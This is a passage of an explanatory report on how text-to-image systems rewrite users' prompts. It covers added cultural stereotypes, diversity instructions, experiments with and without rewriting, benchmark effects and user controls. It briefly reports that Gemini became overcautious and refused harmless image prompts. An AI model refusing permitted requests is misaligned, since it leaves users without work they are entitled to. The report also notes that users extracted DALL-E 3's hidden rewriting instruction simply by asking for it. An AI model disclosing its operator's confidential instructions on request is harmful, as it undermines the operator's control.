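Urman and colleagues applied this approach to culture. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted each in English without naming a country. They then resubmitted each prompt for 31 pairings of language and country, for example in Finnish with "in Finland" added. The rewrites came from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

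To see what the rewriters assume when the user doesn't name a country, the team turned each rewrite into an embedding e and measured

$$d = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no country}},\, e_{\text{country}})$$

A small d means that naming the country changed the rewrite little. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47. This suggests that the rewriters tend to treat a scene without a country as an American one. However, part of the gap may come from language. The prompts about Finland were in Finnish or Swedish, while those about the United States and those without a country were in English.

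The added words are easier to interpret. For each country, the team identified the ten words that most distinguished its rewrites from those for other countries. At least one of these words appeared in 77–96% of rewrites in the Swiss and Nordic sets, whatever the subject. Rewrites for Finland added snow and pine trees even to prompts about advertising or politics. Those for Egypt added pyramids, and those for Mexico added sombreros and mariachi bands. "A person doing sports in Egypt" became someone running beside the Nile with pyramids behind them, and the Sydney Opera House and a koala were added to a request for an Australian opposition politician.

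If a user asks for a picture set in Egypt, one pyramid can be a fair way to show the setting. The pyramid becomes a stereotype when it and the same few other things turn up in pictures of families, offices and elections. The user may also have named the country because they wanted an ordinary scene there. A teacher in Cairo who wants a picture of people exercising for a worksheet probably doesn't need the pyramids.

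To find out whether the rewrites changed the images, Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts to two open generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. The test covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-capable model described each image, and the team compared the descriptions. For each generator, 13 to 15 culturally distinctive words were significantly more common with the revised prompts, and only one or two were less common. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian images, and pubs of the British ones, only with the revised prompts. In the Indian images, bindis and dhotis appeared even with the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

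This is strong evidence that rewriting can add stereotypes, because the same generator produced both sets of images. It is weaker evidence about what ChatGPT users see, because the researchers used GPT-5.4 nano as the rewriter, partly to save money, and ChatGPT may use a different model with a different instruction.

Alsudais also found that DALL-E 3's rewriter added the word "traditional" to 88% of the prompts about cooking but 1% of those about working on a laptop. The word appeared in 50.3% of the rewrites that produced images with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others. That comparison combines all the activities, so part of the gap may only reflect that both the word and the clothing are more common in cooking scenes. In a rewrite about cooking, "traditional" may also describe the dish rather than the clothing.

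The generator probably added some of the clothing itself. Across both systems, traditional clothing was almost as common in the coffee images (42%) as in the cooking images (45%), although DALL-E 3's rewriter used the word in far fewer of the coffee prompts (31.5%) than the cooking prompts.

Adding cultural detail can also correct mistakes. *CulturalFrames* (2025) had human annotators explain what was wrong with images of different cultures, such as missing objects, absent family members or an unsuitable setting. The researchers then took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each of ten countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add the kinds of detail the annotators had found missing. An automatic score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some improvement was likely anyway because the researchers had picked the worst cases, but the idea is sound. Unlike the koala, these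 additions addressed specific complaints.

### OpenAI's decision to diversify people

Companies have a reason to interfere with the generator's defaults. The prompts in the Midjourney test didn't mention gender, but 73.9% of the images across 67 occupations showed a man. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 59.1% of the people drawn by four Stable Diffusion models looked white on average, and the share was slightly higher in the newest model than in the oldest.

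The DALL-E 3 system card describes how OpenAI responded when the people in images from an early trial tended to be white, female and young. The company tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites the prompts, to describe more diverse people when the user hadn't specified them. The card shows images for "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the tuning.

OpenAI acknowledges that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases or conflict with the user's preferences. It also says the resulting mix of people may not match any particular culture or region. Early versions sometimes added people where none belonged. In one example, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In a different example, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man.

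The system card also shows that cost and speed affect what users get. OpenAI scored several set-ups by how closely they followed its own idea of good behaviour. Tuning the instruction raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. The company launched DALL-E 3 without the second step, citing speed, performance and user experience. (The scores have meaning only in comparison with one another.)

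Users got what appears to be the instruction by asking the system for it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests that it was genuine. The text The Decoder published says that people in an occupation shouldn't all have the same gender or race, and tells the rewriter to specify both where bias has been a problem.

A version posted by a user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, goes further by calling for different "DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". Its examples are Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so a rewriter that used only these examples, equally often, would make a third of people white and none East Asian. The meaning of "equal" therefore depended on whoever wrote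 the list.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a report that the equal-probability rule had disappeared from the instruction by January 2024. A year later, Urman and colleagues still received a DALL-E 3 rewrite of "a family" with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle-Eastern children. They had used OpenAI's API, which may have kept a rule that ChatGPT had dropped. The rewriter could also have learned the pattern in training. One rewrite can't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that deleting a line from one product doesn't prove the behaviour has gone everywhere.

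### What Google confirmed about Gemini

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over apparent refusals to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan confirmed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that Google hadn't meant Gemini to refuse to show any group or to produce inaccurate historical images.

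Commentators disagreed about Google's motives. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while other observers saw a well-meant attempt that went wrong. Raghavan himself said that Google has users all over the world and wanted the feature to work well for all of them.

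His statement doesn't mention prompt rewriting, and "tuning" could mean either that Gemini was adding ethnicities to users' prompts or that Google had further trained the image generator, Imagen 2. Readers of Popular AI could easily infer the first, because it discusses the episode alongside OpenAI's instructions in an article about rewriting. Rewriting is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI did add ethnicities to prompts, and a rewriter that ignored the historical setting could lead to these pictures. The revised prompts from that month, if Google kept them, would show which it was.

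### Correcting a default or overriding a choice

The argument for deliberate diversification is that if "a nurse" is left unchanged, the generator's default determines who appears. Most users don't notice a default of 90% women, because they see only a few images. But across millions of requests, it affects what nurses look like on websites, leaflets and slides. Raghavan makes a similar argument about requests for football players or someone walking a dog, where users may want to see a range of people.

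The case against is that users often specify people indirectly. Someone who asks for a Viking doesn't mention ethnicity because the word already suggests it. Popular AI reports that a user making a storyboard in 2022 complained that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next. A developer asked for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewriter gave the children five different ethnicities. The developer wanted to know whether ethnicity could stay unspecified, which is possible, but the image generator would then determine it.

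The two positions are compatible for many prompts. The hard cases are prompts whose context suggests an answer without settling it, such as a nurse in a 1940s field hospital or a family at a village wedding. A rewriter may then mistake a user's choice for a gap, or treat a stereotype as the user's choice.

Even when the prompt leaves the matter open, someone has to decide what mix of people to aim for. Suppose 88% of nurses in the user's country are women (another invented figure). The verbatim prompt's 90% nearly matches that workforce, so the rewriter's 67.6% is a distortion if the target is to match it, but a large improvement if the target is an even split. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes declaring the target openly and then generating prompts to meet it. For "librarian" and "social worker", where the generator had drawn mostly women, an even target produced a more mixed set.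 Declaring a target lets other people see the decision and object to it, though it doesn't justify the target.

Asking for diversity can also overshoot. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), prompts written to increase diversity made DALL-E 3 draw only women as chief executives and software engineers, and made Grok 2 draw few or no white people in several occupations. The wording alone didn't guarantee a mix, so a developer has to count the people in the images to check for one.

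A target can be met only over many images, but a user often wants just one. A hospital that needs a photo-like picture for a leaflet to recruit men into nursing doesn't benefit from a balanced average if its picture shows a woman. The rewriter can't know about the leaflet from the words "a nurse". Diversification can make the service less one-sided overall, but for that hospital it only changes the chance of getting a picture of a man.

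## Testing whether a rewrite serves the user

The hospital can easily see whether its picture shows a man, but a developer has to judge a rewriter across many people's prompts, usually without asking them. Someone else, or another model, therefore compares the images with a text, and the result depends heavily on the choice of text.

### The original prompt or the expanded one

Betker and colleagues print GPT-4's expansion of the prompt "A bird scaring a scarecrow". It describes a large bird swooping towards a weathered scarecrow in a sunlit field. The scarecrow wears tattered clothes and a straw hat, and appears to tremble. If the generator draws a crow startling a bareheaded scarecrow in the snow, the image matches the prompt but not the expansion, which specifies sunlight and a hat. An image with everything in the expansion would match both the prompt and the expansion, but a user who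 wanted a snowy scene for a Christmas card couldn't use it.

On DrawBench, the team judged every image against the original prompt, even when the generator had received an expanded one. This makes it a fair test of whether expansion helps a generator draw what the user asked for. Expansion raised DALL-E 3's pass rate from 70.4% to 81.0%, removing about a third of its failures, and raised the pass rates of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL by 3.4 and 4.2 points. But the judge ignored unrequested objects, so the test did not penalize expansion for adding them.

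The averages also don't show how many images expansion spoiled. A rise from 70.4% to 81.0% could mean that expansion fixed 10.6% of the images and spoiled none, or that it fixed 20.6% and spoiled 10%. DrawBench prompts are also deliberately awkward, with misspellings and unlikely combinations, so expansion may help less with ordinary requests.

The human test of prompt following, in which raters chose which of two images better matched the expanded caption, used 170 captions meant to resemble typical use. The paper reports the results as Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the usual scale, a lead of d points means winning a share of comparisons equal to

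$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

DALL-E 3 scored 153.3 and Midjourney 5.2 scored −104.8, so DALL-E 3 would win about 82% of the time. For style, raters saw no caption and picked the image they would rather get. DALL-E 3 scored 74.0 and Midjourney 5.2 scored 30.9, so DALL-E 3 would win about 56% of the time. Raters answered a different question in each test, so hiding the caption may not be the reason for the smaller lead.

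The 82% measures how faithfully each generator followed GPT-4's expanded prompts. Midjourney received the same prompts, although they may have suited DALL-E 3 better. The test included no images made from unexpanded prompts, so it can't show whether expansion helped.

### Copying a picture, with and without the rewriter

An experimenter can more easily tell whether a rewrite helps if they know what the user is trying to get. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues, reports two experiments of this kind and was published in *Information Systems Research*. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

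Each participant worked with one of three systems, assigned at random:

- DALL-E 2, which has no rewriter.
- DALL-E 3 with its default rewriting by GPT-4.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone, which the paper calls the verbatim condition.

Participants didn't know that the system might rewrite their prompts. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus another $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

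In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image as closely as they could. The 15 targets came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, measured as the cosine between CLIP image embeddings. This measure doesn't use CLIP's text network, so that network's weaknesses didn't affect the results. DreamSim, a measure designed to agree better with human judgments of similarity, gave consistent results.

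The verbatim group scored 0.0164 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0104 to 0.0224. The group with rewriting scored only 0.0069 higher. The share of the gain lost was therefore

$$\frac{0.0164 - 0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 58\%$$

with an interval of 40% to 76%.

Rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's lead over DALL-E 2 by 58%, but MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* states that it degraded performance by 58% relative to the baseline DALL-E 3 group. If the DALL-E 2 group had averaged 0.7000 (an invented figure), the verbatim group would have averaged 0.7164 and the rewriting group 0.7069, a fall of 1.3%.

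The paper puts the full gain of 0.0164 at about 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting lowered scores by about 0.11 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, an image from the verbatim group would score higher than one from the rewriting group about 53% of the time. A user would hardly notice that difference in a single picture. But the new generation of the model brought only a small improvement on this task, and rewriting cancelled more than half of it.

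### Where the loss came from

The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't suit the task. One participant described a blonde woman in a surgical mask and black gloves, holding a red shopping basket. If GPT-4 adds a crowded supermarket that isn't in the target image, the result is a worse copy, however natural the supermarket looks.

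Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn. DALL-E 3 users in the verbatim group wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the gap grew over their ten attempts. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers gave each group's prompts to the other group's generator. Write Q(m, p) for the average score of generator m on prompts written by users of generator p. The total gain then splits in two:

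$$Q(3,3) - Q(2,2) = \underbrace{Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

Of the total gain of 0.0164, the better model accounted for 0.0084 and the better prompts for 0.0079. The researchers estimated each part separately, so the two don't add up exactly to the total. The rewriting group's gain of 0.0069 is close to the gain from the better model alone, as if the participants' learning had added almost nothing.

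That resemblance doesn't explain the loss. GPT-4 may have spoiled prompts that were as good as the verbatim group's, or people may have written worse prompts because the images didn't clearly reflect their changes. Running the rewriting group's prompts again without the rewriter would distinguish between the two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in the verbatim group, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the prompts that reached the generator averaged 77 for similarity to the originals in that group and 44 in the rewriting group. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and the loss compared with no rewriting is probably larger.

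### Designing a logo

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, 1,857 participants each designed a logo from a short brief, with no target image. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley and would be used on beer labels and merchandise.

To score the logos, Jahani and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 nano compare nearly 21 million pairs and choose the logo that better satisfied the brief. They turned the results into a strength β for each logo with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

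$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The average β was 0.8075 higher for the verbatim group than for the DALL-E 2 group. If two logos differed by that much, the stronger would win 69% of comparisons. The rewriting group's average was 0.8337 higher than the DALL-E 2 group's, so a logo from the rewriting group would have about a 50.7% chance of beating one from the verbatim group.

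The paper reports this difference as a 3.2% increase in β, with an interval of −5.6% to 12.1%. The figure matches the change in the gain over DALL-E 2 (0.0262 out of 0.8075), so it can be compared directly with the 58% loss in the first experiment. The increase isn't statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that well-aligned rewriting "can modestly improve performance" goes further than the result supports. The interval corresponds to win rates of about 49% to 52%, so any average effect was small as measured by this judge.

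The researchers attribute the contrast between the experiments to the type of task. That is plausible, because an added detail, such as a sprig of barley, can't contradict a target when the task doesn't have one. But the experiments also took place 18 months apart and used different measures, and nobody assigned participants to tasks at random.

The judge is another weakness. The researchers recruited people to compare about 19,000 pairs of logos, but the raters often disagreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Alpha was frequently below 0.6 for individual briefs, and in several cases it was near zero or negative. The researchers concluded that human scores would be too unstable and relied instead on GPT-4.1 nano, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

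If people disagree this much about logos, an average effect near zero could mean that some users liked the rewriter's additions and others disliked them. GPT-4.1 nano also scored the logos against the brief rather than what the participants wanted. Someone who had pictured a plain black pine tree and got a colourful one could still have scored well.

Both experiments used old generators, and a current rewriter may do better at copying a picture. The systems also had no memory of earlier prompts, so users couldn't ask for the same image without the supermarket. Users could remove an unwanted addition more easily in a conversation, but a rewriter may also carry it into the next picture, as happens with the swordsman's white hair in the sample dialogue in OpenAI's instruction to GPT-4.

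### Benchmark scores with rewriting on and off

Reports on newer generators and rewriters usually give benchmark scores instead of experiments with users. One of the clearest patterns in these scores involves prompt length. *APE* (2026) presents a trained rewriter and also tests Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a rewriter for four generators, using the short and long prompts of the UniGen benchmark.

| Generator | Short prompts, original | Short prompts, rewritten | Long prompts, original | Long prompts, rewritten |
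|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.749 | 0.867 | 0.887 | 0.876 |
| Z-Image-turbo | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 0.749 | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.870 |

Rewriting raised every score on short prompts and lowered every score on long ones. The losses were mostly small, as expected if a long prompt already contains most of what the generator needs. A poor rewriter can lower scores much more. With an untrained Qwen3-4B as the rewriter, FLUX.2-klein-9B's score on short prompts fell from 0.806 to 0.478. Training the same rewriter with APE's method raised the score to 0.846.

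A single overall score can also hide losses on individual measures. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives results with and without the generator's 3-billion-parameter rewriter on the English version of OneIG, a benchmark with five measures.

| Measure | Without rewriter | With rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Text in the image | 0.967 | 0.979 |
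| Reasoning | 0.295 | 0.357 |
| Style | 0.447 | 0.431 |
| Diversity | 0.169 | 0.241 |
| Overall | 0.554 | 0.575 |

The overall score, which is the average of the five measures, rose even though the images matched the prompts less well. The increase in diversity accounts for about two thirds of the net gain. More variety would suit the man looking for wedding cake ideas, but the baker, who has one particular cake in mind, may not benefit.

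On GenEval, ERNIE-Image scored 0.89 without the rewriter and 0.87 with it. The largest drop, from 0.79 to 0.72, was in attaching the right attribute to the right object. Baidu's tables report both settings, but its discussion highlights the 0.89 on GenEval, scored without the rewriter, and 0.973 on a benchmark for long text in images, scored with it. A user who leaves the rewriter on gets only the second score.

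GenEval also doesn't detect what a rewrite adds, because it checks only the required objects, counts, colours and positions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) relies on this when it uses ChatGPT to write 24 versions of each prompt. The versions may differ in style and context, but the same checks still apply.

Gains on general benchmarks can also be small. Liu and colleagues report that FaithRewriter improved overall results on GenEval and DPG-Bench by around 2%, though they note that this experiment wasn't their main focus.

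### When the rewriter answers the question

Rewriting raises scores most on benchmarks that require knowledge or reasoning. On WISE, which covers culture, time, space and the natural sciences, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image scored 0.62 without rewriting and 0.83 with it. Its chemistry score rose from 0.40 to 0.82. The lower scores come from the benchmark's official leaderboard and the higher ones from the paper's own run, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain. For a later version, Qwen-Image-2512, *DisciplineGen-1M* (2026) reports a smaller rise on WISE, from 0.50 to 0.59, and a rise on GenExam from 35.8 to 41.0.

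The gain from rewriting also depends on what the image system can already do. In *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), rewriting raised the accuracy of the open generator HiDream-I1 from 57.0 to 71.5, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 improved only from 78.7 to 81.1. In one of the four categories, GPT-Image-1's accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

A stronger language model can bring a larger gain to the same generator. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of very difficult tasks, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. A 32-billion-parameter version of PromptEnhancer brought almost no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol helped most with lettering and tasks that required a hidden calculation, and very little with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. This may be because the language model can work out an answer and put it into words, but the generator still has to arrange the objects.

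*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with image editors. Each editor received a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, along with a standard instruction to complete the task on the card. The questions ranged from copying a word to arithmetic and general knowledge. Four open editing models answered none of them correctly. With a rewriter that could see the card, they scored between 20.4% and 86.0%. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, all four fell back to 0%.

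The rewriter had therefore solved the problem, and the editor had drawn its solution. The 0% result without a rewriter doesn't measure reasoning alone, because the editors also failed to copy words printed on the card. They may not have treated the card as something to act on. Editing a card also differs from drawing a new picture, but the deletion shows that a few supplied words can produce a large gain.

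In such cases the rewriter does part of what the user asked for. A teacher who wants an image of a blackboard with the answer to a sum benefits from a language model that works it out. But a high score here is weak evidence that the same model can guess which cake the baker has in mind. It also makes the generator look more capable than it is without the rewriter. Chu and colleagues list GPT-Image-2.5 among the closed systems whose rewriter outsiders can't switch off, so even its lower score on GenOlympiad may partly reflect rewriting.

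Rewriting can also make images look better. In *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026), the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 54.36 on Qwen-Image-Bench with the original requests and 62.17 with the largest trained rewriter. The paper's more detailed measures include lighting, composition, layout and detail. A user with no firm idea may well prefer the result, but better lighting doesn't help a user who asked for something specific if the image still lacks it.

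The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) claims that its rewriter "consistently improves" quality, prompt following and reasoning, but illustrates this with side-by-side images and gives no comparison of scores. These images show what the rewriter can do, but not how often it makes a picture worse.

### A test protocol

To test whether a rewriter serves its users, a developer needs participants who want a picture for a purpose of their own. Some of their prompts should be long and nearly complete, because rewriting has the least to offer those. The developer generates several images from each original prompt and several from its rewrite, using the same generator and settings. Using the same starting noise for both versions, as the seed-pruning paper does for its rewrites, reduces chance variation.

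If the budget allows, the developer can generate a third set of images from a prompt that restates the request at greater length without adding any content. Any gain that also appears in this set comes from the form of the text, so the developer could get it without adding content to the request.

The test then needs four kinds of measurement:

1. **Stated constraints kept.** Before seeing any images, two people list everything the prompt specifies, including counts, positions, lettering and things to leave out. They check the list against the revised prompt and then against the images, without knowing which prompt produced each image. The report should give the constraints that rewriting repaired and those it broke as separate figures.
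2. **Additions counted.** The same people mark every detail in the revised prompt that the user neither stated nor clearly implied. They then check how often each one appears in the two sets of images. If the generator draws a sink in nearly every kitchen anyway, the rewriter has changed little by mentioning one.
3. **Additions accepted by the user.** The person who wrote the prompt marks each addition as wanted, unwanted or unimportant, and chooses between images from the two sets without knowing which is which. An addition that the user had in mind from the start should count separately from one that they came to like on seeing it.
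4. **Tasks with and without a fixed target.** Participants also copy a picture that the rewriter can't see, and make something open-ended, such as a logo or a card. The developer assigns people at random to have the rewriter on or off, and lets them revise their images in conversation if the product does.

The third measurement needs to report the share of prompts with at least one rejected addition, as well as the share of additions rejected. Suppose users reject 5% of additions and the rewriter makes eight per prompt. If the rejections are independent, about 34% of prompts contain at least one unwanted detail (1 − 0.95⁸). One such detail, the white icing, is enough to make the picture useless to the baker.

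For the copying task, the developer can measure each image's similarity to the target automatically and have human raters check a sample. For the open-ended task, participants should judge their own images, since strangers may disagree as much as they did about the logos. Rerunning every prompt with the rewriter on if it was originally off, and off if it was on, would show whether the rewriter changed the images directly or changed how people wrote.

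A test with one score per person would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in the copying experiment. A test in which each person judges both versions of their own prompt usually needs far fewer people, so the developer can run the first three measurements with a modest sample and save the large one for the tasks.

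The developer should report results for the two tasks separately and decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable in each. Suppose users prefer the rewritten version for 60% of their open-ended pictures but only 40% of their copies. With equal numbers of each, the average is 50%, and the rewriter appears to make no difference. With separate figures, the developer could leave the rewriter on for people looking for ideas and turn it off for people trying to match something.

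## Showing the rewritten prompt and letting users override it

If rewriting helps people who are looking for ideas and gets in the way of people who are trying to match something, users need some way to tell what it did and to overrule it. Four separate powers are involved:

- knowing that a rewriter changed the prompt
- reading the revised prompt
- editing it before the generator draws it
- switching the rewriter off, so that the generator receives the verbatim prompt

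Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If the baker can read the revised prompt, she can see that the rewriter added the white icing, but that doesn't help much if it rewrites her next prompt too. If she has a switch but can't read the text, she can compare pictures made with and without the rewriter, but she has to guess which words changed the picture.

### OpenAI's two routes

Developers can use OpenAI's image models through two APIs. With the Responses API, which is meant for conversations, a general language model reads the user's message and calls the image generator as a tool. With the Image API, the developer's program sends a prompt directly to the image model.

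According to OpenAI's *Image generation* as of early December 2026, the main model in the Responses API "will automatically revise your prompt". The revised text arrives with the finished image, in a field named revised_prompt, so a developer can read it only after the generator has used it. OpenAI lists options for the image tool, such as size, quality and file format, but none of them turns the revision off.

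A developer can copy the revised prompt, change it and send it again, but this is slow. If the developer sends it through the Responses API, the main model may revise it again. The Image API doesn't use the main model.

It's less clear whether the Image API uses prompts verbatim. OpenAI's *Create image*, the API's reference page from November 2026, describes revised_prompt as "Not returned by GPT image models." Either these models don't revise prompts, or they do and the API doesn't return the revised text. The page mentions a "prompt_rewriter" once, in a list of features that don't work with SVG files, but OpenAI doesn't define it or list it among the settings for developers. Chu and colleagues counted GPT-Image-2.5 among the systems whose rewriter outsiders can't switch off. The Image API is the more direct route, but the absence of revised_prompt doesn't prove that the generator received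 only the user's words.

OpenAI documents some additions on this route. If a developer supplies a mask (an extra image that marks the area to change), OpenAI sends the model additional instructions to guide the edit.

In *Disable GPT-Image-1 default prompt rewrite*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer requests a "disable_prompt_rewrite" switch because they need full control over the prompt the generator uses. OpenAI shut down GPT-Image-1 in October 2026, and the settings it lists for its newer models still don't include such a switch.

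### What a ChatGPT user can see

The revised_prompt field goes to the developer's program, which can display it, log it or discard it. The app's user may therefore have none of the four powers even when the developer has some.

ChatGPT users are in the same position, because they see only what OpenAI chooses to show in the app. The UX Magazine audit found rewritten prompts in the filenames of ChatGPT's images, but few people would think to look there, and OpenAI could change the filenames at any time.

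A user can also ask ChatGPT what prompt it used. If that text is still part of the conversation, the language model may copy it correctly. But it may instead produce a plausible description of the picture, and the user can't tell the difference without another record. Asking twice is only a weak check, since the second answer may repeat the first. A developer with access to revised_prompt can read the rewritten prompt directly.

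### Asking the rewriter to leave a prompt alone

DALL-E 3, which preceded the current models, rewrote prompts even when developers called it directly. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page from May 2026, describes the revised_prompt field as "For dall-e-3 only". Microsoft's *DALL-E モデルを使用する方法を学ぶ*, a Japanese guide to using the model through Microsoft's cloud service, shows the same field next to the image's web address. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026.

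Developers could not turn off prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3, so OpenAI's guide suggested a workaround. They could begin by explaining that they needed to test very simple prompts, then tell the system to add no detail and use the text as it was.

This method is weak because the rewriter has to interpret the request along with everything else, so it may follow the request only loosely or correct something it takes for a mistake. When Jahani and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone, it still changed 59% of them. If a developer resubmitted every changed prompt up to twice, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 79% of prompts would get through unchanged (1 − 0.59³), but each retry would generate an extra image. In practice the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because if GPT-4 corrected a misspelling once, it would be likely to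 correct it again.

When the API returns the revised prompt, a program can easily compare it with the original character by character and warn the user of any difference. It should report even small differences, since adding a single word for "and" changed the picture of the dragon and the phoenix.

DALL-E 3's API also had a style setting with two values, "vivid" and "natural". Current models don't support it, and OpenAI tells developers to describe the style in the prompt. In the Responses API, the rewriter then revises that prompt and may add a more dramatic style even if the user asked for a plain one.

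### Google's switch and its 30-word limit

Google's documentation is clearer about how to switch the rewriter off. As of March 2026, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* covers several versions of the image generator Imagen. The rewriter is on by default, and developers can turn it off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false. Google warns that this may affect image quality and how closely the images match the prompt, but gives no measurements.

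Users can turn the rewriter off, but the API returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Seeing the rewrite matters more for long prompts, because they contain more requirements that it could break. In the *APE* tests, rewriting long prompts slightly lowered the scores of all four generators.

Google's Media Studio, a web page for making images, lets users edit a rewritten prompt before generating the image. The user clicks "Help me write", types a prompt and clicks "Enhance". The rewritten text appears in a box, where the user can change it before inserting it. If users send the edited text to the API instead, the rewriter may expand it again unless they set enhancePrompt to false.

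Google Cloud also publishes a sample response to a request for two images. The 18-word prompt asks for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. The API returns a different rewrite for each image, both more than 100 words long. Both put the raccoon in a white shirt and bow tie against a background of blue, green and yellow. In one, it sits on a surface where its shadow falls, while the other specifies a "proud posture" and sharp shadows.

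Differences between images from one request can come from the rewriter as well as the generator. An app that shows four pictures under a single revised prompt could mislead its users. It should show each picture with its own revised prompt, so that a user who likes one can start from the words that produced it.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Some companies offer separate ways to generate images instead of a switch for prompt rewriting. xAI's *Image generation* describes a tool with which the company's language model writes the image prompt and picks the picture's proportions. It directs developers who already have an exact prompt to separate endpoints for generating and editing images. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, shows in its *Image generation* a prompt field returned with each image. The field appears to contain the text that the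 language model passed to the image generator.

The settings have different names, which makes them harder to find. Black Forest Labs calls its version prompt upsampling, and Ideogram calls its version Magic Prompt. Both have let users turn it off, but developers should check the current default before assuming that a prompt reaches the model unchanged.

With open-weight generators such as Qwen-Image, whose parameters anyone can download, the rewriter is usually a separate program. The person running the generator can save the rewritten prompt, edit it or skip the rewriter. They also need to check for instructions built into the generator's own software, since those in Qwen-Image stay in place when the rewriter is off.

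| Product and date of documentation | Knowing | Reading | Editing before drawing | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, November–December 2026 | Documented as automatic | Yes, with the finished image | No; the developer can edit and resubmit | No switch listed |
| OpenAI Image API with GPT image models, November 2026 | Unclear whether rewriting takes place | No | No | No switch listed |
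| OpenAI API with DALL-E 3, retired May 2026 | Documented | Yes, with the finished image | No | No; only a request in the prompt |
| Google Imagen API, March 2026 | Documented, on by default | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | No; the developer can edit and resubmit | Yes |
| Google Media Studio, March 2026 | Yes, when the user clicks "Enhance" | Yes | Yes | The "Enhance" step is optional |
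| Open-weight generator with a separate rewriter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though built-in instructions may remain |

The table lists what a developer can do or, for Media Studio, what someone using Google's own page can do. Developers can pass these controls on to their app's users or withhold them, and can also add controls that the API lacks. For example, OpenAI's Responses API has no step for editing the rewritten prompt, but a developer could add one by asking a language model for an expanded prompt as ordinary text, letting the user edit it, and sending the approved version directly to an image model.

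### What a verbatim prompt costs

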